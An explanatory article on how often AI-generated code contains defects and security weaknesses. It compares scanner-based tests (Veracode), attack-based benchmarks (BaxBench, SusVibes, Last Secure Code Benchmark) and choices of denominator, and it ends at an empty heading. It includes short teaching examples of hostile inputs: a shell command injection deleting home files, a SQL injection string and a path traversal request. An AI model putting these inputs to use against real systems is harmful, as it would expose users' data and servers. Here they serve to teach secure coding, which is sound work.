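# Defect and vulnerability rates in AI-generated code compared with human code

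## What counts as a defect, and what a defect rate measures

AI-generated code is code that a large language model writes at a person's request. It became common after 2021, when GitHub, the largest host of shared code, released a preview of its Copilot assistant, and by 2026 models wrote most of the new code at the leading AI companies. Researchers have studied how often this code has defects, how often an attacker could exploit it, how soon someone has to rewrite it, and whether human-written code does any better. Their results vary with the method, the programming language and the unit of counting. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers count as a defect and what they divide that count by.

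### Defects, smells, weaknesses and vulnerabilities

A defect, or bug, is a fault in code that can make a program behave wrongly. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example from librealsense, Intel's software for its depth cameras. Copilot replaced a number in a test script with a named constant but never defined it, so the script crashed when it reached that line. A maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later.

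A code smell is a pattern that makes code harder to maintain without making it fail. For example, in ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, the coding agent Claude Code wrote a few lines that load a data file and silently ignore any error. If loading fails, the program keeps running, but anyone who later investigates the missing data will have no error message to start from.

Security needs two more words, and a short piece of Python shows why one will not do:

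```python
def check(host):
    subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True)
```

The function joins a fixed piece of text to the value of `host` and passes the result to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. If `host` is `example.org`, the computer sends one test signal to that address. But a semicolon separates shell commands, so if `host` is `example.org; rm -rf ~`, the computer sends the signal and then deletes the user's files. The same two lines of code are harmless if every value of `host` comes from a list that the programmer typed in, but they let any visitor run commands on the server if the value comes from a box on a public web page.

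The insecure pattern is a weakness. A weakness that an attacker can exploit in a particular program is a vulnerability. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* similarly defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that gives each type of weakness a number. The function above falls under number 78. MITRE's *CWE-78* includes a similar case in which a program runs whatever script a system setting names, which is dangerous if an attacker can change the setting. A vulnerability in a specific product gets a separate label, a CVE number, once it is publicly known, according to *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF.

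Not everyone keeps to these meanings. The glossary published by NIST, the US standards agency, lists several competing definitions of *weakness*, including "poor coding practices" and a defect that may lead to undesirable behaviour. Published studies use the terms just as loosely, and a headline about "vulnerabilities" is often based on a count of weaknesses. Liu and colleagues are more careful than most. In one of their security examples, a Copilot change to a program called hysteria2 used the same `shell=True` setting to stop a system service. The command was a fixed string with no outside input, so nobody could have attacked it as written. They treat it as a future risk because someone might change the code so that outside input reaches the command.

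The totals in the same paper show how much the labels matter. Of 302,579 recorded changes by five AI tools, 9.1% introduced at least one problem, but 89.3% of all the problems were code smells. Security issues were introduced by 5,142 changes (1.7%), and correctness issues, the paper's closest category to defects, by 1,650 (about 0.55%). Treating 9.1% as the bug rate would therefore overstate it more than sixteenfold.

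### How code enters a project, and how researchers find the faults

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores every past version. A commit is one recorded change to the code, and may affect a single line or hundreds of files. A pull request is a set of commits that someone proposes adding to the project. Others can comment on it, ask for changes, reject it, or accept it and merge it into the shared code.

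Most large studies rely on scanners because hundreds of thousands of commits are too many to review by hand. A scanner, or static analysis tool, searches source code for known bad patterns without running it, and each warning it produces is called a finding. Liu and colleagues used Pylint for Python, ESLint for JavaScript and TypeScript, and Semgrep for security. They scanned each changed file before and after the commit, and attributed to the commit only new findings on lines it had changed. This excludes faults that were already in the file.

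Scanners raise false alarms and miss real faults. When two of the paper's authors checked 99 findings by hand, they judged 85.9% to be real problems. The evidence on missed faults is much weaker. The paper reports 100% recall (the share of real faults that a method finds), but its sample contained only code that the scanners had already flagged, so it could not reveal any faults they had missed. MITRE notes that some mistakes are hard for automatic tools to detect because spotting them requires knowledge of the business that the program serves. For example, shop software that applies a discount twice runs without any error, and no general-purpose rule will flag it.

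A scanner's errors distort a comparison between AI and human code unless they fall equally on both, and there is no good reason to assume that they do. The most common finding in Liu's data, with 41,374 cases, was a catch-all error handler like the one in ArchiveBox. A scanner with a rule against these handlers will report more defects for whichever writer uses them more, while a scanner without the rule will miss that difference.

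Other researchers track what happens to code after it is committed. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) checks whether later commits contain words such as "fix" or "revert", and how often people modify or undo a change within 7, 30 and 90 days. This method can detect faults that no scanner has a rule for, but it also counts spelling corrections as defects and misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

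How people work with the model also matters. Assistant-written code consists of suggestions that a person accepts or edits while working, so someone has at least glanced at each piece before it goes in. Agent-written code comes from a model that plans the work, edits files and runs tools with little step-by-step direction. Unlike an autocomplete tool, an agent can test its own code and repair what fails, but a person may not read the code until the pull request is finished, or may never read it. Liu's commits come from tools ranging from editor assistants to Devin, an agent built to work alone, so the rates average over both kinds of code.

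### What to divide by

A fault count means little without a denominator, such as one thousand lines of code (KLOC). Published studies use at least seven different denominators.

| Faults per... | Question it answers | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | How often does a given request yield faulty code? | Test tasks may be harder, easier or more security-sensitive than ordinary work |
| Function | How often is one self-contained block of code faulty? | Functions differ in length and difficulty |
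| KLOC | How densely do faults sit in the code? | Wordy code lowers the rate without removing a single fault |
| Commit | How often does a recorded change bring in a fault? | Some people and tools save many small changes, others a few large ones |
| Pull request | How often does a reviewer face a faulty proposal? | Proposals vary in size, and some code never passes through one |
| Developer | How many faults come with one person's work? | One person may direct several agents |
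| Month | How many faults does the project have to absorb? | The figure rises with output even if the code improves |

Suppose a person and a model each write the same function with one fault in it, the person in 20 lines and the model in 40. They have the same defect rate per function, but the person has 50 faults per thousand lines of code (KLOC) and the model has 25, even though users of either program would meet the same trouble. When the fault counts differ, the choice of denominator alone can reverse which of them has the lower defect rate.

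Even with the unit fixed, a defect rate can measure either the share of units with any fault or the average number of faults per unit. Among the five tools in Liu and colleagues' data, Google's Gemini had the highest share of commits with at least one problem, 14.8%, and Copilot the lowest, 7.5%. Claude had the highest average number of problems per commit, 1.95, and Devin the lowest, 0.89. Neither ranking is strong evidence about the tools themselves because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, people may use them for different work.

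The choice of unit also affects whose code a study includes. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared agents' commits with a separate collection of agents' pull requests and found almost entirely different agents in the two. OpenAI's Codex had the most pull requests but hardly appeared among the commits, while Claude Code had more than 850,000 commits and hardly any pull requests. There were also more new features in the pull requests and more maintenance in the commits. Fault rates per pull request and per commit may therefore describe different tools doing different kinds of work.

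Defect rates per developer or per month reflect how much code is produced, which rates with the other denominators do not show. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI developers' open-source repositories, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. If the number of faults per KLOC stayed constant, that contributor would add almost three times as many faults. The paper also shows how weighting can change a result. Pull requests with signs of AI use received human review less often than the rest, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, as it would if a few very active people accounted for most of it.

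Estimates of how much code AI writes have the same problem. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share depends on whether only merged code is counted. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put it at around 50% of merged lines, but probably closer to 90% if the count included everything useful, such as scripts run once and thrown away. The visible share is much lower in open-source AI repositories, many of them run by AI developers. *Comprehension Audits* found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of its data in mid-2026, and calls this a floor because plenty of AI use leaves no trace. An older study, *Who is using AI to code?* by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), used a classifier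 that recognises AI-written functions by their style, and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of new Python functions from American contributors to GitHub in December 2024. These figures do not form a trend, because lines, pull requests and functions do not convert into one another.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

The question "Is AI code worse than human code?" can mean at least three things. The most direct test is to give a model and a person the same task and check what each produces, so that task difficulty cannot explain a gap. But this test usually covers only raw output, before anyone has reviewed the code and often before anyone has run it.

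Another approach compares the AI-written and human-written parts of code that projects have already merged. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement*, for example, compares how often people revise or revert AI-involved commits and human ones. This code has survived editing and review, and it is the code that users run. However, the tasks are no longer equal, because people choose which jobs to give to a model. Some unlabeled AI code will also be counted as human.

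A manager is more likely to care how a team's results with AI compare with its results without it. Daniotti and colleagues used a version of this comparison to study output. They compared the same programmer in quarters of heavier and lighter AI use, after removing trends common to everyone, and found that a programmer who moved to 30% AI use made 2.4% more commits. Applied to defects, this design would include effects that can't be found by inspecting AI-written code. Reviewers may have less time for each change, and programmers may take on work they know less well. Daniotti's programmers did adopt more unfamiliar software libraries as their AI use rose. AI use can also have good effects on existing code. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken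 a person four years. A defect rate for new AI-written code doesn't count those repairs to old code.

The three measures can disagree even when all of them are correct, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month, all written by people. Sixteen are faulty when first written, and reviewers catch and correct eight of them, so eight faults get through. On the same tasks, a model writes 20 faulty changes per 100, so it does worse in the direct test. But most of its mistakes are obvious, such as undefined names, and reviewers catch 15 of them. Merged AI code then has five faults per 100 changes, compared with eight for human code. The team adopts the model and now merges 200 AI-written changes and 50 human-written ones each month. Ten faults get through in the AI-written changes and four in the human-written ones. The team's monthly total rises from 8 to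 14, although its average change has fewer faults than before.

The results in that example depend on how many faults the reviewers catch, and they now have two and a half times as many changes to read. If they catch only half of the model's faults instead of three quarters, merged AI code has ten faults per 100 changes, more than the human code, and the team's monthly total rises to 24.

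## Scanner-checked coding tests across model generations

The simplest way to measure the security of a model's raw output is to give it coding tasks that have both a secure and an insecure solution. The prompt describes what the code should do and gives no security advice. A scanner checks the code for the specific weakness the task tests for. The security pass rate is the share of tasks where the code does not have that weakness.

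Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of Copilot, in the year of its preview, for *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, most of them based on weaknesses from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous, and asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to finish each one. Using GitHub's scanner CodeQL and their own inspection, they judged about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable. They also varied the wording and surroundings of a single database task. Most changes made little difference, but nearby code had a large effect. Copilot wrote safer database queries when the file already contained a safe one, and more dangerous queries when it contained an unsafe one.

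### How Veracode tests models

Veracode, an American company that sells scanners, has run a similar test on successive generations of models since 2025. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses. Each task is a single function in which a comment replaces some of the code, and the model has to write what the comment describes. In one Python example, the function receives a user's ID and must fetch that user's record from a database. A model could write either of these lines:

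```python
# Insecure: joins the input to the command
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = '" + user_id + "'")

# Secure: sends the input separately
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = ?", (user_id,))
```

Both lines work for an ordinary ID. But if someone enters `' OR '1'='1`, the insecure line retrieves every record in which either the ID is empty or 1 equals 1, which is all of them. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language used for database commands. The secure line treats the same text as an ID and finds no match.

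The other three weaknesses are insecure cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection. Insecure cryptography means using an algorithm that attackers can break. In cross-site scripting, a website puts a visitor's text into a page without neutralising it, so a script hidden in the text runs in other people's browsers. In log injection, a user's text goes into the program's log with its line breaks intact, so the user can forge log entries.

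Veracode chose these four because they matter in practice, each has a secure and an insecure solution, and it considers its scanner accurate enough at detecting them to make manual review unnecessary. It excluded path manipulation, in which an attacker gets a program to open the wrong file, because the fix depends on which files each application should allow.

Its prompts were also bare. Surrounding code would probably influence the model, as it did Copilot, and programmers often don't realise that a request has security implications. The pass rate therefore reflects what a model writes by default. The same model might do better in a project full of safe queries and worse in one full of unsafe queries.

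### Averages and best scores

The first report, in July 2025, gave an average pass rate of 55% across more than 100 models. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) gave 55% again. The average can be compared with the best score in the other three rounds. The October 2025 average here is the plain mean of the 20 scores Veracode published.

| Round | Models listed | Average | Best score |
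|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 20 | 57% | 72% (GPT-5 Mini) |
| July 2026 | 11 | 56% | 68% (GPT-5.5) |
| October 2026 | 18 | 62% | 73% (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol) |

The best score in Veracode's October 2026 results was one percentage point above the previous record of 72%, set in 2025. That is less than the 1.25 points a single task is worth on the 80-task test. Veracode (2026) called the results the first meaningful gain since 2025 and said that the leaders had beaten a previous high of 68%, but that was the high for July 2026. Veracode's summary of the July round, *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), noted that the best score had fallen from 72% the year before.

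The rise in the average is larger but harder to interpret, because each round tests different models. In the October 2025 scores, OpenAI's ten models averaged 61% and the other ten averaged 52%. Leaving out OpenAI's models would have lowered the overall average by 4.4 points, about three quarters of the six-point gain that Veracode announced a year later.

Following each company's models over time gives better evidence of improvement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% in October 2025. Its successor Opus 4.8 scored 62% in July 2026 (Underhill, 2026, *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*), and Opus 5.5 scored 73% in October. This 24-point gain in a year is far too large to be explained by one or two tasks. OpenAI's scores rose less steadily. GPT-5 scored 70%, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 fell to about the level of the older GPT-4.1, which had scored 59%. GPT-5.5 then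 scored 68% and GPT-6-Sol 73%. General capability rose throughout this period, so it cannot be the only influence on these scores.

Models that reason through a problem before answering seem to do better. In October 2025, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini beat the non-reasoning GPT-5-chat by 18 and 20 points. Veracode suggests that reasoning works like an internal code review, or that OpenAI's training included good examples of reasoning about security. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports a much smaller advantage across all models, with reasoning models at 56% and non-reasoning models at 51%.

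Comparisons that go back to 2023 are weaker still. Veracode scans only code that compiles (or has valid syntax, in languages that aren't compiled), and the share of code that passes this check rose from about 50% in 2023 to more than 95% in 2026. The early security rates therefore leave out roughly half of the tasks. Those may well have been the harder ones, so security could have improved somewhat even if the measured rate stayed flat over the three years.

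### Familiar patterns and the flow of data

The average also combines two very different sets of results. The July figures below come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). The October figures come from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a programmer's analysis of Veracode's announcement.

| Weakness | Pass rate, July 2026 | Pass rate, October 2026 | Usual secure solution |
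|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure cryptography | 87% | 87.4% | Name a modern algorithm |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% | Send the value separately from the command |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% | Neutralise special characters before the text reaches the page |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% | Remove or encode line breaks before the text reaches the log |

Veracode attributes the split to what each fix requires. A model can avoid SQL injection and weak cryptography by reproducing a familiar pattern, such as the secure database line above. To avoid cross-site scripting and log injection, it has to work out which values come from users and follow them through the program to where they could do harm. Veracode argues that current models are bad at this kind of tracking.

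The explanation is plausible for large programs, but it fits the test less well because each task is one short function, with no long routes to follow. All four weaknesses also have easy fixes. Python has a standard function that neutralises text for a web page, and one extra line of code can strip the line breaks from a log message. Vonk says log injection has no safe function to call. This is true of most logging tools, but it makes the fix only slightly longer.

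Common practice may explain the gap between the SQL injection and log injection results as much as data flow does. The secure way to write a database query is also the normal way, and it is better even without an attacker, because a surname like O'Brien breaks the insecure version. Cleaning a log message is an extra step that nobody asked for and ordinary users will never notice. A model that copies common practice would therefore do well on SQL injection and badly on log injection without tracking data in either case.

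Missing information is another possible cause. Neutralising text twice garbles it, so a programmer needs to know whether another part of the website already neutralises it. A model that sees only one function cannot find out. Veracode accepts that a model may be unable to tell which values need neutralising, and says it deliberately limited the number of variable names that would reveal this.

The Java results also suggest that data flow only partly explains the pass rates. In July 2026, the average pass rate for Java was 30%, or six of its 20 tasks. Ten of the 20 concern SQL injection and cryptography. Even if all six passes were among those ten, models would have passed only 60% of them, far below the 83% and 87% pass rates for these two categories across all languages. Java has had a standard way to write safe queries for decades, but Veracode suspects that models learned from large amounts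 of old, insecure Java code. If so, the same "pattern-based" weakness can be easy or hard to avoid, depending on whether the safe or the insecure pattern was more common in the training data.

### What the best models must be passing

The pass rates by weakness do not match the overall pass rates. Each weakness has a quarter of the tasks, so the four rates should average to the overall rate. For July 2026 they average 49%, but the overall rate is given as 56%. For October, as Vonk noticed, they average about 50%, and the four language rates average 53%, but the overall rate is given as 62%.

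The headline figures and the breakdowns probably cover different sets of models. Vonk suggests that Veracode may have weighted the categories differently or used more tasks for some than for others, but this cannot fully explain the gap. In July, coding-specialised models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, and no weighting of those two averages gives the headline 56%. Veracode describes the 56% as an average over more than 100 models, but the scores it published for the 11 new ones are consistent with the same figure. Vonk likewise found that the 18 scores from October average 62.1%. If the headline covers only new models while the breakdowns include every model since the start of the series, the breakdowns would be lower and would hardly change from round to round, which matches the published figures.

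Results from old models would therefore be hiding the progress of new ones on cross-site scripting and log injection. GPT-5 Mini's 72% in October 2025 is about 58 of the 80 tasks. Only 40 tasks concern SQL injection and cryptography, so even with a perfect score on those, GPT-5 Mini must have passed at least about 18 of the 40 on cross-site scripting and log injection, or 45%. Yet Veracode (2025) reported pass rates in that round of less than 14% for cross-site scripting and about 12% for log injection. For the two leaders at 73% in October 2026, the same calculation gives at least 46%, if Veracode kept the same mix of tasks.

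The calculation does not show how those passes are split between the two weaknesses. A model could reach 73% by solving almost every cross-site scripting task and no log injection tasks. That would fit Vonk's view that models have learned the standard fix for web pages but made no progress on logs. Either way, the best models do much better on the harder half of the test than the published averages suggest.

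The mix of tasks also means that scores tend to stall near 50%, because a model that passes every SQL injection and cryptography task and fails everything else scores exactly 50%. Six of the 11 models in July scored between 50% and 53%, and many of them were probably close to that pattern. Veracode's finding that security has "stalled" therefore partly reflects the test itself, since many models already pass nearly all of the easier half.

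### Doubtful warnings about logs

Log injection is the lowest-scoring weakness and also the one where a scanner's warnings are most open to dispute. Consider a function that refuses any name containing a line break before it writes the name to the log:

```python
if "\n" in name or "\r" in name:
    return
logging.info("Failed login for " + name)
```

Nobody can use a line break to forge a log entry here. But Veracode says its scanner is not "path sensitive", meaning that it does not work out which values can reach a line through each branch of the code. Such a scanner may still report the last line, because a user's text flows into the log. Veracode considers its results for all four weaknesses highly accurate, but its description of the method gives no error rate for log injection. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of their scanners' findings by hand and rejected about one in seven.

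Whether a plain log statement is safe also depends on context outside the function, because some logging systems encode line breaks automatically. Vonk found an example of safe code in the program that handles sign-ups for his own website. It logs only an error message, never the submitted address, and an earlier check rejects addresses with line breaks. He could rule out log injection only by tracing the address through the whole program.

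Excluding log injection, a disputed category, would raise the average of the July breakdown from 49% to 62%, an increase about twice the gain that Veracode announced in October. The dispute doesn't show that models deserve a high score on log injection, since many of the failures are probably real weaknesses.

### Why 38% is not the failure rate of ordinary code

An average pass rate of 62% means that models failed 38% of the tasks, not that 38% of AI-generated code is insecure. Veracode itself has blurred this distinction. It wrote in its spring update that "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities", and in its summary of the July round it applied the 44% failure rate to all AI-written code.

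Every task in the test gives the model a chance to introduce one of four weaknesses, but most ordinary code does not. A function that sorts a list or calculates a tax bill has no database command to attack and no log to forge. If 50 of a program's 1,000 functions involved one of the four risks, and the model failed on 38% of those 50, then 19 functions, or 1.9% of the program, would have one of these weaknesses. The 50 is hypothetical and the true number varies by program, but real code does have far fewer security findings than the test. Of the commits that Liu and colleagues scanned, 1.7% introduced a security issue, although commits and functions are different units.

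The choice of weaknesses matters just as much. Based on the July breakdown, the failure rate would be 15% if the test covered only SQL injection and cryptography, and about 86% if it covered only cross-site scripting and log injection. Neither figure would be a better estimate for ordinary code. Veracode's test also doesn't cover weaknesses beyond its four, such as path manipulation or a missing check on who may see a page, so a program could pass it and still be easy to attack.

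The scanner also does not check whether the code works. A model could avoid SQL injection by never querying the database. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found such cases extremely rare, but only benchmarks that run the code and attack it test both function and security directly. The models also worked without tools or reviewers. A coding agent that can run a scanner and fix the flaws it finds might do much better than the same model answering once.

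Veracode has a commercial interest in the results, and its announcements recommend its products. According to Vonk, the October post concludes that a mid-range model combined with Veracode's scanner is safer than a top model without checks. That conclusion is close to circular on this test, which counts only faults the scanner can find. The scores are still useful for comparing models on the same tasks, and Veracode also published gains that weaken its case for buying a scanner.

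No people took the test, so the results cannot show whether models write less secure code than programmers do. The 2025 report says that complex data-flow analysis is difficult "even for humans", and many programmers would probably log a user's name without cleaning it. The models would look poor if the human pass rate were 80%, but the best of them would look good if it were 40%. A comparison requires code from both people and models for the same function, as in the benchmark CQBench.

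## Coding tests checked by working attacks

A scanner can point to a suspicious line, but it can't show that the program does its job or that an attacker could break it. Some benchmarks therefore run each generated program twice: once against functional tests, which check that it does what the request asked for, and once against attacks. This Python function, which a website might use to show saved notes, would pass one run and fail the other:

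```python
def read_note(name):
    return open("notes/" + name).read()
```

A functional test requests `shopping.txt` and checks that the program returns the right text. The attack requests `../secret.txt`, where `..` means the folder above `notes`. The testers have already put a random string in that file, so if the program returns the string, the attack has worked. This weakness is called path manipulation. Veracode left it out of its test, but testers who set up the files themselves know which ones the program should open.

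Unlike a scanner's finding, a successful attack demonstrates that a program is vulnerable. A failed attack proves much less, because a different attack might have worked, so the share of programs that pass is an upper limit on the share that are secure. Functional tests are just as necessary, because a program that does nothing would withstand every attack.

### Web back ends

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to web back ends, the programs on a server that handle a site's logins, files and databases. Security experts wrote 28 scenarios, each describing a small application and the web requests it must answer. A model writes each application in each of 14 frameworks (ready-made toolkits for web programs) across six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks. The tests reach the application mainly through web requests, so the same attacks can be run against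 code in any language.

OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time, wrote correct programs for 60% of the tasks, and programs that were both correct and secure for about 29%. Dividing one by the other gives the share of working programs that withstood the attacks:

P(secure | correct) = P(correct and secure) / P(correct)

The vertical bar means "given that". For o1 the result is about 48%. Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) later tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet on BaxBench in *AutoBaxBuilder*. They found that 81% of its solutions were correct and 60% were both correct and secure, which gives 74%. They left out attacks that exhaust a server's resources, because these often exploited behaviour that the task didn't specify. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from an easier test.

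The same researchers had GPT-5 write new tests and attacks for the original 28 scenarios. The new attacks broke more than twice as many existing model-written programs as the experts' attacks had, and a manual audit of the 71 new attacks found only one unsound. The new attacks were stricter mostly because they covered more variants and more types of weakness. For example, the experts had tested a file-search application for path manipulation, and GPT-5 also tried to make the application run commands. On 40 new scenarios, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's programs were correct in 83% of tasks and both correct and secure in 36%, so 43% of its correct programs were secure, instead of 74%. Like Veracode's pass rates, these percentages compare models on one test and do not estimate how secure ordinary code is.

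### Features added to real projects

BaxBench applications are written from scratch, but most programming changes existing code. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes to test agents on such changes. They started with more than 20,000 recorded security fixes in open-source projects and kept the Python fixes that also added tests. For each fix, they took the version of the project just before it, had an AI agent delete the flawed feature, and had another agent write a request for the feature that left out security. The agent under test must put the feature back. The projects average 236,000 lines of code. Each project's older tests check whether the code works, and the tests added with the fix check whether it is secure. The benchmark has 186 tasks covering 79 types of weakness.

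One task concerns the password check in Django, a popular web framework. The secure version does extra work when an account has no usable password, so that every failed login takes about the same time. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned immediately in that case. It passed the functional tests, but an attacker could have timed the responses to learn which usernames exist.

Claude 4 Sonnet running in SWE-agent, an open-source agent program, had the best functional score in the study. It solved 106 of the 186 tasks (57.0%), but its solutions were both correct and secure for only 22 of the 186 (11.8%).

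Newer scores come from Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents and runs its own version of SusVibes. This version excludes tasks whose security tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess, and its percentages correspond to 179 remaining tasks. The scores below for older models are from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and those for the three newest are from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). All the models ran in Claude Code.

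| Model | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure share of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 (45.3%) | 11 (6.1%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 140 (78.2%) | 19 (10.6%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 132 (73.7%) | 26 (14.5%) | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 108 (60.3%) | 35 (19.6%) | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 132 (73.7%) | 58 (32.4%) | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 156 (87.2%) | 67 (37.4%) | 43% |

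Endor Labs gives no credit for fixes that an agent found in the project's history, looked up online or remembered from training. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Opus 5 would lead Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3% if remembered solutions counted. Scores also vary with the agent software. Fable 5's code was both correct and secure in 29% of tasks when Endor Labs ran the model in Cursor, an AI code editor, about ten points more than in Claude Code.

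Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, extended this kind of test to seven languages. They made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities, one each for rewriting the affected function, the whole file and a larger part of the project. Six recent agents wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks. The best agent, Fable 5, wrote code that was both correct and secure for 25.1% of the tasks, and no agent secured all three versions for more than about 12% of the vulnerabilities.

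### More secure solutions without safer code

Claude Sonnet 4 produced 11 secure solutions and Opus 4.6 produced 19. The number rose because Opus 4.6 produced more working solutions; the secure share of working solutions stayed at 14%. Merging every solution that passed the functional tests would have included 121 vulnerable ones from Opus 4.6, compared with 70 from Sonnet 4.

Opus 5 solved eight fewer tasks than Opus 4.6 but solved three times as many securely, because a larger share of its working solutions were secure. Fable 5.1 then produced nine more secure solutions than Opus 5. That gain came from solving more tasks, since the share of working solutions that were secure slipped from 44% to 43%.

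The ratio can also mislead, because each model solves a different set of tasks. A stronger model also solves harder tasks, which may be harder to secure. In SWE-agent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 34 SusVibes tasks, 12 of them securely, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 69, 24 of them securely, so the ratio was 35% for both. But when Zhao and colleagues compared models only on tasks that all of them had solved, Gemini 3 Pro was 1.3 times as secure as Gemini 2.5 Pro in SWE-agent and less secure than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the other two agent programs. The models shared at most 34 solved tasks in SWE-agent, so a few solutions could have decided the result there.

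### Tasks that people had already got wrong

The poor SusVibes scores do not show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the project's original, human-written code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. By design, that code scores 0% and the later human fixes score 100%. Neither figure measures how often programmers get such features right.

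Suppose programmers write 1,000 security-sensitive features and make a mistake in 50 of them, and a benchmark is built from those 50. A model that also makes mistakes in 50 of the 1,000 features might make 25 of them on the benchmark and 25 on features that the programmers got right. Half of the model's code on the benchmark would then be vulnerable, although it made no more mistakes overall than the programmers did.

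The selection also affects what SusVibes can show about testing, because every task comes from a case where the functional tests missed the original flaw. Flaws that a project's tests caught before anyone committed them never became tasks. This weakens Haynes's conclusion from the Endor Labs results that passing functional tests "tells you nothing about security".

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* has the same limitation, and Wu and colleagues also favoured the vulnerabilities with the largest fixes and the largest projects. BaxBench avoids the problem because experts invented its scenarios, but it also lacks human-written solutions for comparison.

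### Security instructions and their cost

Wu and colleagues did not mention security in their main prompts. They then repeated the test on four models, adding one sentence to request code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The arrows below show how the results changed.

| Model | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure share of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 28% → 53% |
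| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 24% → 44% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 25% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 24% → 27% |

For three of the models this is a very large return on one sentence, with almost no loss of function. DeepSeek's model hardly benefited.

More detailed help improved security much less in Zhao and colleagues' test. Their agents already had a mild security reminder in the main runs. When the researchers also asked Claude 4 Sonnet to pick the likely weaknesses from a list before starting, its secure solutions rose from 22 to 27, but its working solutions fell from 106 to 93. Telling it exactly which weakness to avoid gave 28 secure solutions and 103 working ones. Even with that information, the model rarely wrote a secure feature, so forgetting about security can't have been its main problem. The newer models in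 Wu's test may be better at acting on a reminder, but the two results are hard to compare because the tasks differed and Zhao's main runs already included a reminder.

An instruction can also look more effective than it is if it leads a model to produce less working code. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes runs on the 28 BaxBench scenarios in which a model received a set of relevant security requirements. In one run, P(secure | correct), the share of working applications that were secure, rose from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21), but the number of secure applications rose by only one. In two runs with a coding agent, the share rose from 70% to 83% and from 75% to 84%, while the number of secure applications fell from 16 to 15 and from 18 to 16. Differences of one or two applications could easily be chance, but the counts show no sign of the large gain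 that the percentages suggest. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that another method, in which a model first analyses the specific risks of a request, also improved security on BaxBench but modestly reduced correctness.

### Review and repeated revision

Agents can often find their own mistakes when asked to review their code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, took C and C++ projects, removed code that had once contained a known memory flaw, and had agents write it again. When an agent reproduced the flaw, they asked that agent to review the code for bugs, and on average the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. This is good evidence for making review a separate step. But the test covered only vulnerable code, so it doesn't show how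 many false alarms the agents would raise about safe code, or whether they would repair the flaws they found.

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla and Joshi (2025) found that code became less secure when a model was repeatedly asked to improve it. They studied 400 code samples across 40 rounds of "improvements", using four styles of prompt, and recommend that a person check the code between rounds. A plausible explanation is that each rewrite could remove a safeguard that no test covers. The results may not apply to current agents, which came after the experiment and can run tests as they work.

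Taking more steps doesn't seem to make an agent's code much more secure either. In Wu's results, Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and produced secure solutions most often. Three other models took about twice as many steps and produced them less often. For most models, secure solutions took about as many steps as vulnerable ones, which suggests that the extra steps went into making the code work.

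### Why security may lag behind capability

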